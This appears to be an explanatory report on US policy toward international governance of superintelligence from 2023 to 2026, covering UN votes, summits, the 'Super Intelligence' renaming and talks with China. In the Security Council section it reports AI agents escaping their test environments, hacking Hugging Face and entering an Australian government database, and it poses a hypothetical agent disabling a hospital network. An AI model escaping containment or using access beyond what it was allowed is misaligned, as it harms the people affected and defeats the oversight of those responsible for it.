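# The US government's position on international governance of superintelligence

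## What "superintelligence" and "international governance" mean

In September 2026, the United States told the United Nations that it rejects any global scheme to control superintelligence. In the same week, it agreed with China to hold talks on the technology and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

Whether these two decisions contradict each other depends a good deal on how the terms are defined. Researchers have used "superintelligence" in one sense since the 1990s, and the word gained a second meaning in Washington that same month. "International governance" can mean anything from a conversation between ministers to a world body with the power to forbid a company to train a model.

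### The research meaning and the official one

Researchers mostly follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, in defining superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in practically every field. His 1998 essay made the comparison with the best human brains and included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. A chess program that beats every grandmaster falls far short of this definition because it can do nothing else. Bostrom leaves open how a superintelligent machine would work and whether it would be conscious.

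Journalists explain the word in much the same way. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) describes hypothetical machines that exceed human ability across a broad range of tasks. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* makes superintelligence the last stage in a sequence, after today's single-task systems and AI on a par with humans. Officials outside Washington have also used the word this way. In his September 2025 speech to the Security Council, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, Britain's David Lammy told diplomats that their phones already carried superhuman expertise but placed superintelligence "on the horizon", which implies that he meant something more than very good AI.

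The second meaning comes from President Donald Trump, who uses "super intelligence" as a new name for artificial intelligence. He proposed it in his speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, complaining that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the military news site Defense One, pointed out at once that the name was already a term of art. On September 29, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Older regulations and contracts keep their wording. The full text of the order appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

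The order describes SI in two inconsistent ways. In the opening section, Trump justifies the name by citing the powers of frontier systems, the most capable current models. The section that defines the term sets no capability threshold and applies it to whatever federal law already counted as artificial intelligence. Under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records, that means machine-based systems that, for objectives people have set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment. On a plain reading, this includes spam filters and programs that suggest films. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* also reports this deadline, which fell on November 28. The 2020 wording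 applies until the President or Congress replaces it.

Trump has tried to get others to adopt the name, with mixed success. In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, would soon make it mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and might not survive a free-speech challenge. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to the term. But China's state news agency was still writing "AI" when the two men met again in November.

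The scope of the US position depends on which definition of "superintelligence" is used. On September 23 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for ...". Under Bostrom's definition, he refused international control over machines that nobody has yet built, and left open the possibility of international rules for hospital software or chatbots. He refused international control over all AI by the definition that Trump signed six days later, and took no particular view of machines that surpass humans.

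News editors disagreed on which he meant. News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) explains the word as Trump's term for artificial intelligence. Yeni Safak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*, about the same speech, explains it as frontier AI, which falls between the other two readings.

The broad reading has better evidence. Seven months before the September speech, Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). His September sentence appears to repeat that refusal with "superintelligence" in place of "AI". He also called the United States "the leader in frontier superintelligence" in that speech, which makes sense only if superintelligence already exists. A machine of the kind Bostrom described would also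 count as AI under the 2020 Act, so the broad refusal includes the narrow one. But that doesn't show that Washington has considered the narrow case on its own.

The renaming also broadens American promises. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying after the November summit that the two presidents had agreed that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In the official sense of SI, that promise covers software that armed forces already use, whereas in the research sense it would cover only weapons that do not exist. This report therefore uses "superintelligence" for what Bostrom described and "SI" for the administration's word for AI in general.

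### Six forms of international governance

"Governance" is used nearly as loosely. According to a United Nations transcript of the 2025 debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as precedents for AI. The two work very differently. Under arms control treaties, countries have often inspected each other's bases, whereas in civil aviation governments agree on common standards and each national authority applies them to its own airlines.

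Six forms cover most of the range. The ranking in the table depends on how much of the final decision leaves the national capital.

| Form | Who decides | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Each government, for itself | Nobody | Nothing, since nobody has promised anything |
| Incident warning | The government that learns of an event decides whether to report it | Nobody; silence comes to light only after the harm | Protest and lost trust |
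| Shared technical standards | Experts and officials draft them; each state or company chooses whether to adopt them | Auditors, customers and national regulators | Lost certification or sales; legal penalties only where national law adopts the standard |
| Treaty that each state enforces itself | States agree on the duties together; each writes its own law | Each state's own regulator | The state punishes the company; other states can protest, go to arbitration or suspend their own duties |
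| Agency with inspectors | States set the rules by treaty | The agency's staff | The agency reports; member states decide on penalties |
| Body that licenses or forbids | The body itself, case by case | The body itself | The body withdraws the licence, and member states must shut the activity down |

Dialogue, warnings and standards are forms of coordination. States talk, alert one another or align their rules, but each still makes its own final decisions. An inspection agency or licensing body is a global authority because it can set, check or enforce rules that bind states or AI developers. A treaty falls between the two if it binds states but leaves each one to enforce it, with no outside body checking compliance.

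This kind of strength is separate from how strict a rule is. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Guterres has called for a binding treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. A ban is one of the strictest kinds of rule, but if each state polices its own army, states are still enforcing the treaty themselves.

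### One incident under each form

Suppose a company in country A runs an AI agent, a program that works towards a goal through many steps with little supervision. During a task, the agent breaks into the network of a hospital group in country B and disables it. Ambulances divert to other hospitals and surgeons cancel operations. Nobody in A's government ordered this or knew about it.

Even without any agreement on AI, country B's police can investigate and the hospitals can sue. But under general international law, a state is not responsible for a private company's acts merely because the company is on its territory. The International Court of Justice stated in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights, but here country A knew nothing.

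If the two countries have only a dialogue, B's ministers can raise the matter at the next meeting, and A's ministers can answer however they like. Any benefit comes from earlier talks, in which officials may have shared a method of testing agents that would have caught the fault. B's ministers also at least know whom to call.

An incident channel could warn the hospitals some hours earlier. Once A's government learns what the agent is doing, it alerts B, and the hospitals disconnect the machines that are still working. But A's government can only pass on what it knows. If A's law does not require companies to report such events, the government may hear of the attack from B. The sender must also judge which events are serious enough to report. The arrangement between Washington and Beijing has similar gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*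 (2026) observes that public statements do not specify who would staff the line or what happens after an alert.

Shared technical standards would have most of their effect before the attack. Suppose experts from both countries had agreed that every agent must carry an identifying credential, keep a log and respond to a stop command. If the company followed the standard, B's investigators could trace the intrusion to it quickly, and the operator could halt the agent. If the company ignored the standard, it broke no law unless A or B had made the standard legally binding. B could do that for products sold in its own market, but this agent came in from outside.

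Under a treaty that each state enforces itself, A has promised to require such safeguards by law and to punish companies that neglect them. The Budapest Convention of 2001 takes this approach to cybercrime, with each party making hacking a crime at home and helping the others gather evidence. B now has a right to A's cooperation, and the company faces prosecution, but by A. If the company is a national champion and A goes easy on it, B can complain against A, but may spend years pursuing the complaint.

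An agency with inspectors removes the need to take country A's word. Inspectors might have visited the company beforehand and found the safeguards missing. Afterwards, they could examine the logs and publish findings that neither government controls, but they could not switch the agent off. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, holds a veto. If country A were either of those two, an AI agency built on this model could establish the facts but probably could not get the Council to act on them.

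Only a body with the power to license or forbid models could have kept the agent from running despite A's objection. The company would have had to apply for a licence before training or releasing the model, and the body could have refused. After the attack, the body could have suspended the licence, and every member state would have had to cut off the company's compute, the processing power the agent runs on. No international body has such power over a general-purpose technology. The closest existing example is the International Seabed Authority, which has the narrower job of granting contracts for mining the ocean floor outside national waters.

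Kratsios's speech addressed both ends of this range. He accepted dialogue, provided that it does not "drift towards global governance", and rejected a "global regulator". With China, the administration has also accepted incident warnings. It expects to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not go as far as common standards. The administration's position on a treaty that each state enforces itself is unclear. Kratsios said that Americans would legislate for themselves and urged other countries to do the same. Such a treaty could fit that advice, though he did not propose one.

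### Who speaks for the United States

The President sets the policy, signs the orders and meets Xi in person. Under him, several offices share responsibility for the subject. OSTP, the White House science office, has presented the US refusal abroad. Kratsios led the delegation in New Delhi and spoke at the Security Council. As the President's science adviser, he must also propose the new definition of superintelligence. The State Department conducts diplomacy in general, including at the UN, and would normally negotiate a treaty.

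The Treasury has the leading voice on the talks with China, which is unusual for a finance ministry. Bessent announced plans for the talks in a speech that also covered tariffs and farm purchases. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, his department is also to devise a secret benchmark with the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, that determines which systems count as frontier models.

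The Commerce Department administers export controls, the rules that require a licence to sell or give access to goods such as advanced chips abroad. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met, it restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that State and Treasury helped draft the restrictions, so the department that leads the talks also worked on them. Trump has since added a Super Intelligence Task Force, and Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* mentions the appointment of Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its chair.

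Only the stronger forms of international governance would involve the Senate. Under the Constitution, the President can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present consent, so 34 senators can block one when all 100 vote. A dialogue, an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods needs no such vote, and a later president can end it without one. Presidents also make some binding agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote, either on their own authority or through an ordinary law that both houses pass. But Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before an international agency's inspectors could enter private American data centres, as it did in 1998 to let international inspectors into chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

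## How US policy changed from 2023 to mid-2026

Between November 2023 and February 2026, the United States signed or endorsed a series of international texts on AI, refused one, and voted against several more at the UN. Most of the signatures date from Joe Biden's presidency, and most of the refusals from Donald Trump's second term. Neither administration agreed to a global authority over AI. The only treaty among the texts has never bound the United States, which signed but did not ratify it.

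The US was already backing voluntary international agreements on AI in Trump's first term. In 2019 it endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and welcomed a similar set from the G20. In 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts these steps. Trump's later refusals broke with his own earlier practice as well as Biden's.

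### What the Biden administration signed

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, the European Union and more than two dozen other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, warning that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to study the risks together and to keep meeting, but each government remained free to choose its own policy.

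Biden's diplomats then took the subject to the UN, where the General Assembly adopted an American draft resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote on March 21, 2024. More than 120 other states had backed the text, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), and it stressed human rights at every stage from design to use. It covered only civilian AI and created no new body. The resolution was a recommendation, because the Assembly can set up UN bodies and spend UN money but cannot order a government to regulate a company. In July 2024 the United States also supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity.

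The United States signed one treaty in this period, the Council of Europe's AI convention, on September 5, 2024. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Countries that join the convention must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, they can either apply the convention's rules directly or address the risks in another way. They may exempt activities that protect national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. They report to one another at a conference, and there are no inspections.

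The convention binds only the states that ratify it, and each state enforces it itself. Signing alone creates at most a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while the government decides whether to ratify. Signing was still a larger step than Bletchley, because Biden's officials accepted in principle that a treaty could place duties on the United States in this field.

Later that month the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, again without a vote. In it they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The compact was not binding either. The United States did not block it under Biden, but the Trump administration later attacked the two bodies that came out of it.

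The last of these arrangements was a network of AI safety institutes, which are government teams that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Officials from nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, with the United States as its first chair. The members agreed to run tests jointly and compare methods. They had no power to stop a model's release, and the American institute could see companies' models only through voluntary agreements.

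CSIS concludes that the Biden-era steps "embraced the role of international institutions in governing AI". That is right if "governing" includes discussion, shared principles and common tests. But Biden's officials never offered an international body a say over which models American companies could train or sell. Biden's officials also held talks on AI with China, which a later section covers.

### Paris and the AI Action Plan

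Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance attended the Paris summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry, according to SpaceDaily. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which China signed.

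The declaration was not binding, so the United States was not avoiding any legal duty by staying out. Vance told the audience that the world needed international regulatory regimes that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and CSIS notes that American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance at this stage. Vance spent much of the speech criticizing European regulation, and he was probably not yet taking the harder line that Kratsios set out at the UN in September 2025.

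The administration set out its wider policy in America's AI Action Plan, a list of instructions and recommendations for federal agencies that the White House published in July 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, lists the third pillar's priorities for agencies: exporting American AI to partners as a package, countering Chinese influence in international bodies, strengthening export controls, and coordinating with others on national security risks.

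America's AI Action Plan said that too many efforts at international governance favoured "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", as quoted by CSIS, and that Chinese influence over such efforts was growing. It told American officials to use their position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

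Officials could follow that instruction only by taking part in the international bodies, so the written policy in July 2025 was to stay in them and contest what they produced. Scott and Pan criticize the plan for dwelling on China's influence in these bodies without explaining what the United States itself wanted from them.

### The votes at the United Nations

On August 26, 2025, the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the annual dialogue, as it had promised in the Global Digital Compact. The UN library lists the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) as "adopted without vote", so the United States did not vote against it, although American officials have since criticized both the panel and the dialogue.

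Adoption without a vote shows only that no member objected strongly enough to demand one, not that every member supported the text. At the same meeting, the US delegate called for a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. Earlier that summer, the United States had also cast the only vote against a resolution on working with national parliaments, which passed by 153 votes to 1. The United States was clearly willing to object alone, but the UN's summary of the day, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports no American statement on the AI resolution. Perhaps officials thought the AI text harmless, or had not yet settled on the harder line.

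Some American objections at the UN in this period had little to do with AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolutions on UN Cooperation with Parliaments, Civil Society Participation* covers a resolution on AI in Central Asia from the same summer. The United States let it pass, but dissociated itself from a paragraph that reaffirmed the UN's 2030 development goals. It also opposed a planned AI centre in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, as duplicative and said it would not help pay for it. Its delegates made the same complaints about development goals and duplicated work in debates on quite different subjects. A count of American "no" votes on AI therefore reflects both a view about AI and a general impatience with the UN.

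The US took a harder line four weeks after the August resolution. On September 24, 2025, Kratsios spoke at the Security Council debate where Lammy described superintelligence as "on the horizon". Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, quotes Kratsios as rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Many other speakers wanted formal limits on military AI, among them Lammy and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, who chaired the meeting. According to CSIS, no other country joined the American objection.

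Kratsios also dismissed the main reason other governments gave for acting together. He called concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out or permanently cripple humanity, an "ideological fixation" and grouped it with social equity and climate "catastrophism". He offered partner countries American technology on which to build their own AI systems, instead of common rules. The Stimson Center, a research institute, remarked on how far the American tone had moved from earlier statements. When Guterres launched the new dialogue the next day, no American official took part, though Microsoft and Meta did.

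On September 23, the day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that bans such weapons but has no inspectors. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that he also said the UN could play a "constructive" part in projects of this sort. The two speeches differed in tone but are compatible, because Trump was offering AI as a tool for enforcing an existing weapons treaty, whereas Kratsios was refusing to let international bodies govern AI itself. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, was hopeful, saying that people had misread Washington's scepticism and that the US could still lead within the UN process.

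In autumn 2025, the United States argued in a statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that attempts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies were "counterproductive". *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the committee approved two resolutions on military AI on November 6 over American and Russian opposition. In December the full Assembly adopted both, along with a third on autonomous weapons, and the United States voted against all three, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

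| Subject of the resolution | What it asked for | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Informal exchanges among states in Geneva | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | Further exchanges and work towards a future instrument | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in the command of nuclear weapons | Human control and oversight | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The United States voted against the resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Belarus also voted against the one on autonomous weapons. A year earlier, under Biden, the United States had voted for the previous resolutions on both subjects.

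In its written *Explanation of vote* on the resolution on military AI, the United States promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The resolution only arranged a round of talks, but the American delegation feared these could be a first step towards a regime with central control over the technology and over American forces. It welcomed talks with other nations on military AI, provided they took place outside the UN.

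The nuclear vote is weaker evidence of a change in US policy on AI. France and Britain also voted no, and neither shares the US hostility to UN work on AI. All three governments had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They more likely objected to the rest of the text, in which the Assembly made its demand "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

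The Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 experts on February 12, 2026, by 117 votes to 2. This time the United States asked for a recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated. The countries voting in favour included American allies in Europe, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday.

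The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Although she formally objected to the panel "as currently constituted", her charge of overreach would apply to any UN panel on AI, however its members were chosen. The charge would have applied equally in August, when her government let the founding resolution pass.

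The panel's task is to summarize research in an annual report. *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, describes the whole new UN structure as "mostly powerless". By February 2026, US opposition at the UN had expanded well beyond global authority to include a group of scientists writing a report.

### New Delhi

Eight days after the panel vote, at the fourth of the annual summits, held in New Delhi, Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He complained that forums such as the UN dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and praised the organizers for replacing "safety" with "impact" in the summit's name.

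The United States and China both endorsed the summit's joint declaration, which was released late on Saturday, February 21 (Fortune, 2026). The USA is number 86 on the official list of endorsers from the AI Impact Summit (2026), as published by an Indian embassy. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 endorsers on the day of release and 91 three days later. Before the release, the American news site Common Dreams (2026) had reported that the United States would apparently not endorse the declaration, which was a sensible guess after the speech and after Paris.

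The United States could endorse the declaration with few concessions and without contradicting anything in Kratsios's speech. The signatories described the schemes in it as voluntary, and several as non-binding too. On security, they endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures" and whatever policies would allow innovation. They promised to respect national sovereignty and did not mention catastrophic risk, the UN panel or the UN dialogue.

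Neither declaration was binding, so legal force cannot explain why the United States refused the Paris one and endorsed the New Delhi one. The reason was probably their content. In Paris, governments had supported closer coordination of international governance and emphasized making AI sustainable for the planet, both of which the Trump administration disliked. In New Delhi, they emphasized spreading the technology, which suited the US delegation because it had come to sell AI. Kratsios told his hosts that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology available, and that countries should not wait until they had tried to build everything themselves, according to Telegraph India. The United States may also have endorsed the declaration out of courtesy to India, with which it was pursuing an AI partnership at the time.

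With this endorsement, the US joined a voluntary compact with China, Russia and Iran. This also corrects CSIS's interpretation of Kratsios's speech five months earlier, in September 2025, that he was sceptical of voluntary compacts as well as UN rules.

### What changed and what did not

The clearest change was in venue. Biden's officials used the UN General Assembly to spread American principles and sought as many co-sponsors as possible. Trump's officials came to see the UN as the wrong place even to discuss the subject, and preferred to deal directly with partners through technology exports and bilateral agreements. Scott and Pan, writing in June 2026, found that the administration had focused mostly on exports in its work abroad since the Action Plan.

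Official views of risk changed almost as much. In 2023 the United States endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm from advanced models. In February 2026 Kratsios told a summit that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" would protect established companies from competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. The Action Plan still addressed national security risks, and Trump said that AI carried real risks. But Kratsios mocked the broader fear that the technology itself could cause a global catastrophe.

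It is harder to separate the change in tone from the change in substance. Biden's diplomats were far friendlier to international institutions, but they gave them no authority over American companies. Those companies faced no more binding international rules on AI at the end of Biden's term than at the start, and Trump's refusals removed none. The refusals may have affected future rules, however. Under Biden, the United States had signed a treaty and let the UN start building institutions, and either step could have led to stronger rules. Trump's officials tried to stop that process early because they believed that discussion at the UN tends to lead to UN control.

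Technical cooperation continued under new names that omit the word "safety". The American safety institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the international network later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Scott and Pan nevertheless count the network among current efforts that the United States and its allies could build on to create a system for sharing information about AI risks.

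| Date | Text or forum | US action | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | No |
| March 2024 | General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Drafted and led; adopted without a vote | No |
| September 5, 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention | Signed, did not ratify | Only on states that ratify |
| September 22, 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Let it pass without a vote | No |
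| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | Founding member and first chair | No |
| February 2025 | Paris summit declaration | Refused to sign | No |
| Summer 2025 | General Assembly resolution on AI in Central Asia | Let it pass, but rejected one paragraph and opposed a new AI centre | No |
| August 26, 2025 | General Assembly resolution creating the AI panel and dialogue | Let it pass without a vote | No; it set up UN bodies without regulating AI |
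| September 24, 2025 | Security Council debate | Rejected "global governance of AI" | No text to sign |
| December 2025 | Three General Assembly resolutions on military AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear command | Voted against all three | No |
| February 12, 2026 | Appointment of the AI panel's 40 members | Asked for a vote and voted against | No duties on states |
| February 21, 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | No |

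## The US case against a global authority

Until September 2026, the US rejection of global AI governance had come mostly from Kratsios and from American delegates in UN meetings. On September 22, Trump rejected it himself before the General Assembly, and Kratsios repeated the rejection to the Security Council the next day. They gave several reasons, which rest on different premises and don't all justify rejecting the same thing.

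### What Trump and Kratsios told the UN

Trump's UN speech lasted about 38 minutes, according to Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*, and covered Iran, Cuba and drug cartels as well as AI. In it, he rejected any globalist scheme of control for "the Artificial Intelligence being spoken of so much now" (Tulsa Today, *President Trump At The UN*, 2026). Kratsios said only "superintelligence" when he repeated the sentence, but Trump's wording leaves little doubt that the refusal covers today's AI.

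Trump's opposition to global AI rules was part of a broader rejection of global authority. He also told the Assembly, "There is no global government", and promised no global taxes while he was president. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that he acknowledged super intelligence "brings challenges", as every major new technology does, but promised to encourage it, "not rein it in". MeriTalk reports that he said the United States was ahead "by a lot" in a race with China, and that the government would monitor the technology and use its existing law enforcement powers where necessary.

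Kratsios had a harder audience at the Security Council. France, which held the presidency that month, had called the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, came to ask the Council for international safeguards.

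Kratsios answered that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures". He said his government's primary responsibility was to ensure that advances benefited American citizens and protected their liberty, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He said Washington had already worked with AI companies on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate repairs to software vulnerabilities, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. He said other governments should build their own expertise and institutions. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports his view that international cooperation should concentrate on sharing best practices.

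### Where dialogue turns into governance

Kratsios said the United States was committed to diplomacy on emerging technology, but he warned that dialogue at the Security Council or anywhere else must not "drift" towards global governance. He did not say how to tell when dialogue has drifted that way.

The worry has some precedent. Governments that meet every year tend to want results, and a general agreement can lead to a stricter one. In 1985 they agreed in the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer, and two years later they limited particular chemicals in the Montreal Protocol. The 1992 climate convention led to binding targets for rich countries at Kyoto in 1997. But the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol without ever ratifying it, so it was never bound by it. Talks can produce rules that American companies have to follow in other markets, but they can't impose treaty duties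 on a country that declines them. The UN Security Council can give orders to unwilling states, but the United States has a veto there.

Gill, the UN's technology envoy, denied a year earlier that any drift was under way. He told NBC News that it was a "misrepresentation" to say the UN was getting into regulation, because regulation stays with sovereign states (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). That fairly describes the UN's current powers, but Kratsios was right that some governments want it to have more, even if he overstated the danger of merely talking. At the September meeting, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN and establish a global mechanism for governing AI, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

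The State Department had taken a slightly different position in June 2026. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, said at an Atlantic Council event that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* reports that he also saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He added that the administration had not yet decided how to coordinate.

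Helberg's and Kratsios's positions are compatible because Helberg sorted cooperation by subject and Kratsios sorted it by form. Governments can coordinate on a concrete harm while each keeps the final decision. Helberg's list also covers more than it first appears to. For example, an American company's AI agent inside an Australian government database is a cybersecurity threat, and an official can treat it as one without accepting a broader theory about machines escaping human control.

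### Legislatures that voters can remove

Kratsios told the Council that the American people's representatives would make the rules for Americans. He was assuming that people should be able to remove whoever makes the rules they live under, and that voters cannot remove the staff of an international agency. Steidler's *Kratsios On AI*, a short piece for the Lexington Institute, a Virginia think tank, welcomed the same message in Kratsios's 2025 speech, summarizing it as a respectful but firm notice that the UN would not dictate American AI policy.

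This is a serious objection to a body that licenses models or writes binding rules on its own authority, but it is much weaker against a treaty that each state enforces itself. Voters can remove the president who negotiates such a treaty, the senators who consent to it and the members of Congress who write it into law. The treaty would constrain later Congresses only loosely, because American courts apply a newer statute over an older treaty if the two conflict.

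Russia made a similar case at the same meeting. Its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI, and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. Russian voters have little prospect of removing their government, so he was defending sovereignty rather than accountability. Kratsios conflated the two by advising every government in the room to regulate for its own people, whether or not those people could vote it out.

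The most direct answer is that AI developed or used in one country can harm people in another, who have no vote there. Australians had no say over the company whose agent entered their government's database. Americans would have no say in a country where somebody used AI to engineer a pandemic, a case that Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* raised in response to Kratsios's 2025 speech. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that individual countries could not contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Better laws in other countries would help, but Americans can secure them only through some kind of agreement.

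A second answer is that the legislatures may not act. Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to ban American states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the ban, and Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced a similar bill that September, Common Dreams reports. Supporters of such bills can say that Congress is elected too and should set one rule for the whole country, but that defence depends on Congress writing one.

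### A slow regulator that never goes away

In New Delhi, Kratsios had argued that AI adoption could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". He objected to central control in general, including by the US government. The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that in the same session he praised Trump for repealing a Biden-era rule that had restricted AI exports and put partners such as India in a "second tier". If models change within months and a regulator takes years to write rules, the rules will fit systems that nobody uses any more, and people will wait longer for the benefits of newer ones. Once a regulator exists, its staff also have a reason to keep it going.

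People outside the administration accept at least half of this argument. The Stimson Center wrote of the 2025 Council debate that AI technologies "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form", and that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. For example, after UN members agreed to create the scientific panel, they took 17 months to staff it, even though it only writes reports.

Some rules, however, don't have to keep up with the technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the Council that countries start with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. That ban would apply equally well to next year's models. But the objection about speed is strong for testing standards, because tests go out of date quickly. An international agency could let its technical staff update the tests without asking governments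 each time. This would strengthen the democratic argument against the agency, because it would give more power to officials whom voters can't remove.

Kratsios also complained in New Delhi that a focus on safety protects established companies from competition. The Council meeting gives this complaint a little support, because Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both asked for common international standards there. A sceptic could point out that their companies can afford compliance costs that might put a smaller rival out of business. That is a reason to examine their proposals closely, but it doesn't make them wrong.

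### Rivals at the table

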